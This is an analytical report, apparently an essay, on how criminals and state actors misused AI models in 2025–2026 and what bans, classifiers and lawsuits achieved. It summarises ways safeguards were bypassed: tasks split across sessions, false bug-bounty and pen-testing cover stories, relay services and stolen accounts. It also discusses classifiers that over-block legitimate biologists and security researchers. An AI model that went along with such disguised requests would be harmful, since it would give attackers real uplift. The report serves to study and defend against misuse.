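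The figures can't measure how much material exists, because they depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* makes this point about the rise in videos, and adds that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. Analysts identified 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of 2026, about 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

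The foundation calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for people who make this material, who can run the models offline and train them further on abuse images. Some dark web forums warn members not to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company could keep records and identify them, and some ban members who try. These offenders care more about anonymity than the many hackers who go to great lengths to keep using commercial models. The warnings and bans are some of the best evidence that monitoring pushes offenders towards open models, though they come from particular forums whose members are probably more cautious than most.

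Offenders also share small add-on files that adapt an open model to a particular person or subject. Analysts found 202 adapted models on one forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors or young athletes. People who use these files don't have to get around any refusals, because the files are made to produce illegal images.

The harm to real children can last long after the original abuse. The foundation describes a woman it calls Olivia, who was abused by someone she trusted between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained freely available models on the images of her abuse.

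Other victims had never appeared in abuse images before. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after boys used "nudify" apps to turn ordinary photographs of them into fake nudes, or shared the results. The apps are made for this purpose, so the boys did not have to bypass any safeguards. A British service that helps children get intimate images of themselves blocked online had received 420 reports of apparently faked pictures by October 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025.

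The foundation rejects the argument that artificial images could be a harmless substitute for real ones. It cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 users of abuse material, in which 37 percent said they had sought contact with children after viewing it. The survey predates the current image models and can't establish that viewing the material caused them to seek contact. British police take the same view as the foundation. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026) quotes Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency, who said that AI material "fuels and escalates offending" and that police were making arrests.

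The Grok scandal of January 2026 involved a commercial model with weak safeguards. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reports an outcry after users found they could simply tell the chatbot to sexualise pictures of women and children. X, which hosts Grok, then said it would stop the chatbot editing images of people in revealing clothes and would block users from generating similar images of real people where the law forbids them. Ofcom, the British regulator, continued its investigation. The article mentions no jailbreak, whereas Storm-2139's customers had to work round Microsoft's filters to make their images.

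### Weapons software and two bombings

The most advanced weapons project in Anthropic's September report belonged to GTG-87001, the engineering cell in northern Yemen. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, running several instances at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

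Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The members split the work between sessions and hid what the software was for. Much of the software that steers and stabilises a rocket has civilian equivalents, and the cell started from a publicly available autopilot, so a single request could plausibly have come from a drone hobbyist.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong, so Anthropic infers that the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. But the members had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so they could continue after Anthropic banned them.

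The other projects are not known to have been used either. A small team of Russian freelancers built software for a swarm of explosive drones and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. They designed the system to choose targets, including people, and to order detonation without human approval. They got past Anthropic's regional block by routing their traffic through rented servers. Eight of the nine accounts linked to them were used only for ordinary freelance work.

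The Chinese military researcher who ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude was building software to plan attacks on air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. The software went through 12 versions, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used it in an operation.

Some of the weapons work was procurement. An employee of a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong that could supply European goods despite trade controls. Claude drafted emails that described the buyer vaguely as a research organisation. Anthropic acknowledges that requests for quotes and supplier lists look routine individually. But the employee also had Claude write briefings that openly described how to evade the controls, and splitting the work into small requests can't explain why the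 safeguards allowed those.

Two bombings in the United States provide clearer evidence of injury, but investigators did not describe a jailbreak in either case. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He died and seven other people had minor injuries. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available online and warned him against harmful or illegal acts. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had researched explosives with an AI chat application, which they did not name.

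### Scientists who hid their location or purpose

All five of Anthropic's biology cases involved working scientists in places where the company doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic does "not assert that they intended harm", and it withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger the scientists. It reports no release of a disease or toxin, no injury and no finished weapon.

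All five scientists or groups got past the regional block, but the content safeguards had mixed results. The classifiers stopped the chikungunya requests that exposed the rerouting platform, and they kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. They did not stop a relay's customer from drafting, in about an hour, a grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox and mpox. Claude Opus 5 drafted even the central hypothesis and the experimental plans. The classifiers treated the work as acceptable because its stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes. Anthropic points out that knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system could also help someone strengthen a virus.

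In another case, a researcher used Claude to collect and redesign venom molecules, mainly as possible painkillers and antidepressants. The collection also included molecules that cause paralysis, and the researcher cited papers on the risk of misuse. Anthropic's classifiers mostly did not flag the work because the compounds were new. The researcher had to evade a regional check, but Claude did not refuse the requests.

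The last researcher was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and used Claude to write quarterly progress reports. The researcher told the model to keep the descriptions vague and hid the identities of a bacterial toxin and of proteins from a dangerous virus. The researcher may have been trying to conceal the work from Anthropic, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished research confidential.

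Even an honest account of a project may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

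## What bans, stronger classifiers and court cases have achieved

When a developer finds misuse, it usually closes the accounts involved and looks for others run by the same people. It then uses the evidence to improve its safeguards and warn other companies. The people it banned may be opening new accounts by then.

### From a ban to new detection rules

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It excludes accounts with too little detail to classify, so the total was higher. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that Anthropic's September report gives no broader figures on the misuse the company detects. Without those figures, or a count of banned users who came back, outsiders can't calculate how often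 a ban works.

Developers can learn what to look for by studying the accounts they ban. Guru and colleagues gave each of 832 banned accounts a risk score from 0 to 100. The 54 accounts that had used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques most common among high-scoring accounts.

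The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which had a risk score of 100, stood out because an AI agent linked its techniques into a nearly continuous attack. A list of those techniques would not have identified it, because it used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Anthropic is therefore also developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous steps.

Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but there is no sign that a year of bans pushed attackers towards less dangerous uses.

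Google follows much the same cycle. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, reports that the hacker who posed as a contestant in a hacking competition used that story for several weeks. Google changed Gemini and its classifiers after the hacker had already got help with phishing and break-ins. Joyce also acknowledges that Google has no direct way to stop criminals from building their own AI tools.

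Sharing evidence can help when an operation depends on several companies. Anthropic told other AI labs how the deceptive dating apps had used their models, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps evaded app store review. Its September report also included indicators of compromise, which critics had faulted its account of GTG-1002 for omitting.

### The operator who returned within days

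The clearest failure of a ban involved the covert platform for virologists. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that hid the users' location, and shared its findings with governments and other labs.

The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the platform's users still reached Claude through partner companies with zero data retention. By then, the platform was sending other companies' models the biology requests that Claude would refuse.

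The chikungunya research continued too, and Claude helped edit the results. The original grant application proposed making the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The later documents described the changes mainly as a loss of function. Anthropic doesn't say whether the experiments had changed or only the wording.

The operator lost some accounts and a few days to the bans, but kept its software, developers and customers. When Anthropic suspects accounts belong to a relay, it now tries to identify the organisation behind them so it can act against the whole group. Even that may not be enough, since Alibaba moved to a second pool after losing nearly 5,000 accounts.

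### The bird flu researcher

Classifiers worked better against the researcher studying highly pathogenic avian influenza, who had also evaded the regional block. The researcher connected through a rented American server, used an automatically generated email name, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

The work was at an early stage, but Anthropic had good reason for concern. The plan was to give the virus mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread, and the researcher's data suggested the group probably had physical samples. Related viruses have killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently between people.

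The classifiers confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had lighter safeguards because Anthropic considered them too weak to give an expert meaningful help with dangerous biology. Anthropic judged that the researcher had received "primarily clerical assistance", but it included study design and ideas for experiments in that description, which many scientists would not call clerical. The researcher also kept using the models for weeks, so presumably found them useful.

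Anthropic's judgement is still plausible, because neither model could do expert-level biology. But this kind of protection depends on the least protected model staying weak, and developers regularly replace old models with better ones. It also depends on the classifier treating the subject as dangerous, and the classifier did not do so when the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted the grant application on smallpox-related viruses.

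### The bypass behind the June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer, and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

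The US government did not publish its order to suspend access to Fable 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

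The bypass does not seem to have helped attackers much. When Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Ma (2026) reports that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research said it was not geared towards offensive use. None of these accounts connects the technique to a criminal.

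Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

A high block rate offers less protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban the account first, but attackers do try many methods to find ones that work. Anthropic found that one AI lab had sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

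Developers also need to judge which successful jailbreaks matter. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easily someone could find the technique and turn it into an attack. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on how much it added, since weaker models could do the same things.

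### No known cyberattacks with Fable or Mythos

Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. The only misuse case in its September report that involved either model class was illicit distillation.

One reason for caution is that customers could use Fable for only about nine weeks of that nine-month period, from 9 to 12 June and then in July and August. Most of the campaigns in the report began when it was unavailable.

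Restricted access could explain the absence of cases on Mythos, but not on Fable. The restrictions on Mythos were also imperfect: in April, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using leaked information about the company's practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it had used it continuously since release and still had access when the story appeared. Misuse of a restricted model can evidently continue for some time before anyone stops it.

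Anthropic found that Zhipu's researchers gave up on Fable and switched to models they thought were less protected, which is the best evidence that the safeguards themselves helped. Before Fable's launch, government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

Some misuse could still have gone unnoticed, especially if the requests looked like legitimate security work. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable conversations for 30 days, which makes later detection easier but not certain. Hackers could also use Opus instead, which was good enough for the campaigns in the September report. The safeguards probably drove some attackers away from Fable, but nine weeks without a known attack is too short a period to judge how well they would hold up in the long run.

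### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Unlike an account ban, a lawsuit can target the people who build and sell a bypass. In December 2024, Microsoft sued members of Storm-2139, the network that sold access to its image generator, in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft did not name the defendants at that point, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025). Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that a judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website the company considered instrumental to the scheme.

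After the seizure, members speculated about one another's identities and began fighting among themselves. Information Security Buzz reports that some also published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, which led to attempts to harass the lawyers. Microsoft said it named the four alleged developers to stop their conduct, dismantle the operation and deter others.

Microsoft was also preparing to refer people to law enforcement. These accounts date from the first months of the case, so they don't show whether the court later ruled against the four or prosecutors charged anyone. They also don't establish that the network stopped operating, and a Virginia court that can seize a website has much less power over a developer in Iran or Vietnam.

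Developers' reports on misuse of their commercial models usually end with the developer closing accounts and passing information to the authorities, so they are a poor guide to arrests and convictions. A prosecutor would have to prove who was using an account, which stolen keys and resellers make harder.

### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic designed Fable's classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer disguised attacks get through. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about security or biology, so specialists in those fields were probably blocked far more often. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

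Anthropic later relaxed some of these restrictions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new safeguards produced 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the improvement came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do before it was withdrawn.

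Biologists faced much broader restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Even ordinary health questions were sent to a less capable model. An August update reduced biology-related redirections by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests.

Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not use Fable for much of their work, although Opus 5 could help them considerably.

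Developers have set up programmes that give vetted professionals more access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security teams apply for capabilities that the company blocks for other customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted organisations can use that model for cybersecurity and life sciences research. Access for biologists came more slowly, and as of August 2026 Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in a programme for using Mythos-class models in the life sciences.

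OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might affect legitimate security work, and invited some researchers to use more permissive models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes identity checks meant to include defenders of all sizes, although the most permissive model initially went to a limited group. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red access levels.

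An account approved for one of these programmes is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary account. Criminals have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors and evaluators, and the group that got into Mythos Preview did so partly by using a contractor's access.

Safeguards can also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable was a problem for businesses that didn't want the company to keep their data. Anthropic plans to let them store the data in cloud systems they control while it still checks for misuse. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, the same kind of arrangement that hid the virologists' conversations.

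## How much of the harm depended on getting past a safeguard

Safeguards inconvenience honest users, so it matters how much harm they prevent. A criminal who jailbreaks a model and then robs someone might have committed the same robbery with another model, or with no AI at all. To estimate how much harm a safeguard can prevent, investigators have to judge what the criminal would have done if the jailbreak had failed.

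### AI uplift and bypass uplift

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. This section calls that "AI uplift" to distinguish it from "bypass uplift", which is the extra harm an actor causes by using a model whose safeguards they have got past instead of the next best tool.

Suppose a fraudster robs 20 people with a jailbroken commercial model. He would have robbed 15 with a free open model and 8 without AI. The AI uplift is 12 victims (20 minus 8), and the bypass uplift is 5 (20 minus 15). A perfect safeguard on the commercial model would have spared five people, but not the other seven who lost money because of AI.

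The result also depends on whether other companies' models would have refused. If the fraudster could have defrauded 19 people with a rival company's less protected model, the first company could have spared only one person by refusing. Sparing all five would have required both companies to refuse. Some attackers are already set up to use several companies' models. A Chinese espionage group in Google's September report could send the same kinds of request to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security.

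The AI uplift and the bypass uplift can move in opposite directions. If open models improve until the fraudster could rob 19 people with an open model and 21 with the commercial model, the AI uplift rises to 13 and the bypass uplift falls to 2.

Stolen access differs from other bypasses because the theft itself harms the account holder. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, dealt with several break-ins in 2026 in which intruders ran up AI charges on the victim's cloud account. Help Net Security reports that some bills passed $100,000 in a day and that the worst reached $1 million in total. These companies would have lost nothing if the intruders had run an open model on their own computers, so almost the whole bill counts as harm that depended on the bypass, whatever the intruders did with the model.

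In the fraudster's case, investigators could at best count the 20 real victims. The 15 and the 8 would always be estimates.

### Five questions to ask about a case

To judge how much the harm in a published case depended on getting past a safeguard, it helps to ask whether there was a safeguard, whether it blocked the request, how the actor got past it, whether the output reached a victim, and whether another tool would have worked.

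The table applies them to the theft of Mexican government data, the Chinese studio that had Claude pose as people on dating apps, and a campaign by a threat actor that the security company CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that the campaign began on 17 October 2026 and used a freely available attack framework and a DeepSeek model to target more than 200 organisations.

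| Question | Mexican data theft | Dating apps | VAPOR PANDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was there a safeguard? | Yes, Claude's refusals | Yes, regional and account checks as well as refusals | Very little against hacking |
| Did it refuse? | Yes, early on and at times later | No refusal reported | No refusal reported |
| How did the actor get past it? | A false claim of a bug bounty, then a detailed plan | Access through resellers | No bypass reported |
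| Did the output reach a victim? | Yes, on government networks | Yes, at least 25,000 people | Yes, at an unstated number of organisations |
| Would a substitute have served? | Perhaps for part of the work | Probably | The actor was already using one |

Bypassing the safeguards probably mattered most in the Mexico case. The attacker kept arguing with Claude instead of switching to a model that refused less, which suggests that Claude was useful enough to justify the effort. Open models were also much worse at hacking at the time. In October 2025, a US government centre found that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40 percent on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. But the attacker also consulted ChatGPT, and an experienced hacker could have exploited some of the agencies'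 weaknesses with ordinary tools.

The dating studio's personas sent about 170,000 messages a day. If one person could write 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 writers to replace the software, so AI made a large difference. Getting past Claude's safeguards may have made almost none, because the studio already had another company's model suggesting replies for its human workers and probably didn't need Claude.

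VAPOR PANDA's campaign is not known to have benefited from bypassing a safeguard. AI may still have helped it a great deal, because the AI agents pursued several ways into each network at once and tried another when one failed. CrowdStrike thinks a single operator could not have covered so many targets by hand.

These three cases are unusually easy to assess. Most published accounts of break-ins don't say whether the model refused anything.

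### What 832 banned accounts can show

Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned Claude accounts in a year-long study, a broader sample than case studies, which can't establish what is typical. They summarized what each account had done, identified the hacking techniques in each summary, and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

Most users wanted help preparing for an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 percent) used Claude to develop malware. About 65 percent used it to disguise files or code, 56 percent to collect data from computers, and 55 percent to weaken a victim's defences. Only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a network. The median account used 16 techniques. Claude Code was used by 80 percent of accounts.

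During the year, looking up the user accounts on a hacked system became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent more common, while building attack tools became 12 percent less common. These small shifts fit with the growing share of accounts rated medium risk or higher.

The risk score adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these rather than multiplying them so that a zero for one would not cancel the others. Someone who built working malware but never used it can therefore score highly. That makes sense for a company that wants to catch such people early, but it makes the score a poor measure of harm.

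In the most disputed finding, Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score and found that skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the remaining score. Skill therefore accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in risk (0.28 squared). They conclude that less skilled people can now do work that used to require experts.

However, the sample would not include skilled hackers who hid well or used a private model. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues for this reason that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. Leaving those attackers out could also make skill look less important than it is.

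Cisco Talos concluded nearly the opposite from the prompt logs it recovered, finding that an actor's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. The man with the bulk-mail operation had Claude-style agents do most of his engineering, but his system's email signatures failed Google's checks every day, and Gmail began to limit his messages. A French-speaking hacker used a model to help build a tool for stealing passwords and keys. The tool collected more than 3,000 source files, but some of its features didn't work as advertised.

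Both findings could be right, because they measure different things. Guru and colleagues largely scored what people asked for and how much Claude contributed, whereas Talos could often see whether the result worked. A novice and an expert might both get a program for breaking into a server, but perhaps only the expert would notice that it didn't work.

The study can't measure either kind of uplift. It has no comparison group of hackers working without AI, and it doesn't report how many of the 832 users were refused or got past a refusal. It counts users who tricked Claude into writing malware the same as users whose requests Claude never refused.

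### National warnings and breach counts

Breach statistics cover far more victims than the AI companies' reports, but most were not designed to detect AI use. One widely quoted figure comes from the American telecoms company Verizon. About 31 percent of the breaches in its 2026 report began with an attack on a software vulnerability, according to Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Such attacks overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. The share was 20 percent a year earlier, and Mishcon de Reya cites the rise in support of Anthropic's findings. But the figure doesn't show whether the intruders had AI help, and people were attacking unpatched software long before chatbots existed.

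The AI section of Verizon's report covers 793 threat actors whom Anthropic had acted against for misusing Claude, according to jcmunera's *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst*. Guru and colleagues supplied this analysis, which used 11 of the 12 months of data in their own report, so the section doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's study.

The British and American warnings from late 2026 give more detail about AI because the attack frameworks leave traces on victims' systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the incidents it had seen since September had disrupted services and breached systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that attackers were taking minutes to find weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Many of these weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, came from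 years of neglected maintenance rather than software bugs.

The NCSC's annual figures don't show a matching rise in serious harm, so they don't support the claim that AI had already made serious attacks on Britain more common. The agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in its latest year and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that it had handled 429 incidents the previous year and classed nearly half as nationally significant. The agency may have changed its categories, and reports received are not the same as incidents handled. The latest review also came out on 3 November, so it may include little of the autumn's activity.

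The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving attack frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA gave no number. The FBI did not publish a victim total with its alert of 13 November either. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese news report, says researchers had found more than 1,600 control panels for one framework open to the internet, and that the FBI thought the real number was much higher. The number of panels doesn't show how many victims there were, and some panels may belong to legitimate testers.

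On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* links the warning to recent break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, the FBI's national crime database and the Agriculture Department. The New York Times had reported that officials increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China, using one of the frameworks. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

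Japan has the most dramatic figures. Companies there reported fewer than 200 leaks from cyberattacks a month until June 2026, then 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. In the first 16 days of October they reported 830, or about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September. The reports since April covered 260 million people's records, more than twice Japan's population, so they must count many people more than once.

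*Double Trouble*, a Japanese news article, says that many of these breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI tools, but the count doesn't record which tools attackers used. Another possible reason for the jump, which the article also mentions, is that many companies use the same cloud providers, so a single break-in can lead to many reports. Companies must report within three to five days of discovering a breach, so some October reports may concern earlier attacks. The count leaves out financial and telecoms firms, so the total could be too low.

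The table summarises what each source can identify.

| Source | What it records | AI use | A jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 832 accounts | Techniques in banned accounts' activity | Yes, in every case | Possibly from the conversations, but it gives no count |
| Verizon's 31 percent | How intruders first got in | No | No |
| NCSC warning, November | Incidents involving attack frameworks | Yes, from traces of the frameworks | No |
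| FBI warning, December | Intrusions with AI-powered tools | Yes, though without a published count | No |
| Japan's breach reports | Personal data leaks that companies reported | No, officials and reporters infer it | No |

### DeepSeek as a substitute

The autumn attacks are some of the best evidence on whether attackers need a jailbroken American model. The FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' copies of one framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated, which the FBI attributed to their abilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

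The framework was built for penetration testing, so an attacker who uses it to break into a company already has a cover story. If that story works on the model every time, the attacker gets past any safeguard without noticing it was there.

Researchers at the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 had described the same preference in August. The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks* quotes its chief analyst, Charles Li, as saying that Western models were "highly sought after" but took much more effort to bypass. This is good evidence that safeguards influence what attackers use. It also suggests that the bypass uplift is above zero, since hackers would not want Western models so much if DeepSeek were just as useful.

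Price also limits misuse, so safeguards aren't the only barrier. TeamT5 had seen no attacks with Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. According to Help Net Security, Google's September report also listed the cost of premium models and computing power among the main barriers to criminals' use of AI.

Attackers who settled for DeepSeek could still do a lot. TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. The groups may also have had more staff or more orders from the state, so AI doesn't necessarily explain the whole increase. Its researchers also could not always identify which model the groups used. Some hackers still used American models for particular jobs. For example, one small Chinese company that sells hacking tools asked ChatGPT for help with software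 to decrypt a stolen Signal database.

Getting past safeguards probably added little to mass attacks on weak passwords and neglected systems in late 2026, because attackers were already carrying them out with a cheap model that rarely refused. It probably added more to difficult operations, such as finding unknown flaws, and to attacks in 2025, when the open alternatives were weaker. In the government test of October 2025, DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100 percent of tests using public jailbreak prompts, and the American models in 5 to 12 percent, according to TechRepublic. But an attacker who chose DeepSeek at that time to avoid refusals gave up a lot of hacking ability.

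### The dispute over the scale of harm

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the people it had banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working, mostly to save time. It found no new tactics and no sign that its models had given anyone novel offensive capabilities, and it said the models had consistently refused outright malicious requests. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. The estimate doesn't measure losses, though, and a scammer can send one message to thousands of people.

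A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains. In February 2026, however, it again described productivity gains, in scouting targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May it wrote of "industrial-scale" use, but said that hackers most often used models for research and troubleshooting, much as other people do. It had seen no breakthrough in AI propaganda.

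ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that by September, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was willing to assume that all threat actors used AI and had benefited from it. Even after finding the automated exploit server in November, Google said that only the speed and scale of intrusions had changed.

Anthropic made the strongest claim, writing in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. It said a hacktivist, various criminals and a state espionage operator had each kept up campaigns against many victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic considered this a greater danger than AI's ability to write new exploits.

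These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody in the dispute argues that most attackers are using new techniques. MeriTalk quotes CISA as saying that the frameworks don't change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made the same point about AI in general, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. OpenAI was also writing about less capable models, nine months before the framework in the FBI's alert came out, so it could have been right in 2025 even if Anthropic was right in 2026.

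Experts disagree about whether speeding up old methods of attack creates a different level of danger. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that it does. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Roth points out that skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and most organisations faced only crude automated scans. AI agents are cheap enough that attackers can use them to closely examine everyone's forgotten websites and old code. If Roth is right, much of the harm added by AI will fall on small victims whom no skilled hacker would previously have bothered with, and counts of nationally significant incidents will miss it.

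Speed alone is weaker evidence. Some of the autumn's attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, but we can't tell how much time AI saved without a comparable figure for similar attacks by people. Speed also helps defenders in one way, because today's agents are careless and easy to detect, and Ireland's cyber security centre expects decoys to work on them.

The disagreement about safeguards is partly over what counts as a failure. When ChatGPT refused to write malware but then wrote the separate parts, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success and described the parts as not inherently malicious. Cisco Talos lists splitting work this way among the methods that defeated safeguards.

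Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" but considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open models. Rescorla therefore wants policymakers to focus on limiting the damage from misuse. This argument is strong where an open model is good enough, as it was for VAPOR PANDA, but it barely applies to unsophisticated users, whom a refusal may stop altogether.

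The companies also have an interest in how people see the problem. OpenAI benefits if readers believe that its models refuse malicious requests and add little to what criminals can already do. Anthropic has argued for government testing of AI models and sells restricted access to its strongest ones, so it benefits if people take the danger seriously. But admitting that Claude carried out attacks embarrasses Anthropic, which makes those admissions more credible than its praise for its own safeguards.

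Google and Cisco sell security products and services, and Hultquist followed his November findings with a call to "embrace agentic defence", according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft sells both AI and security. Public agencies don't sell products, but one that has just been breached, as the FBI reportedly had, may prefer to talk about the speed of the attackers' tools rather than the state of its own systems.
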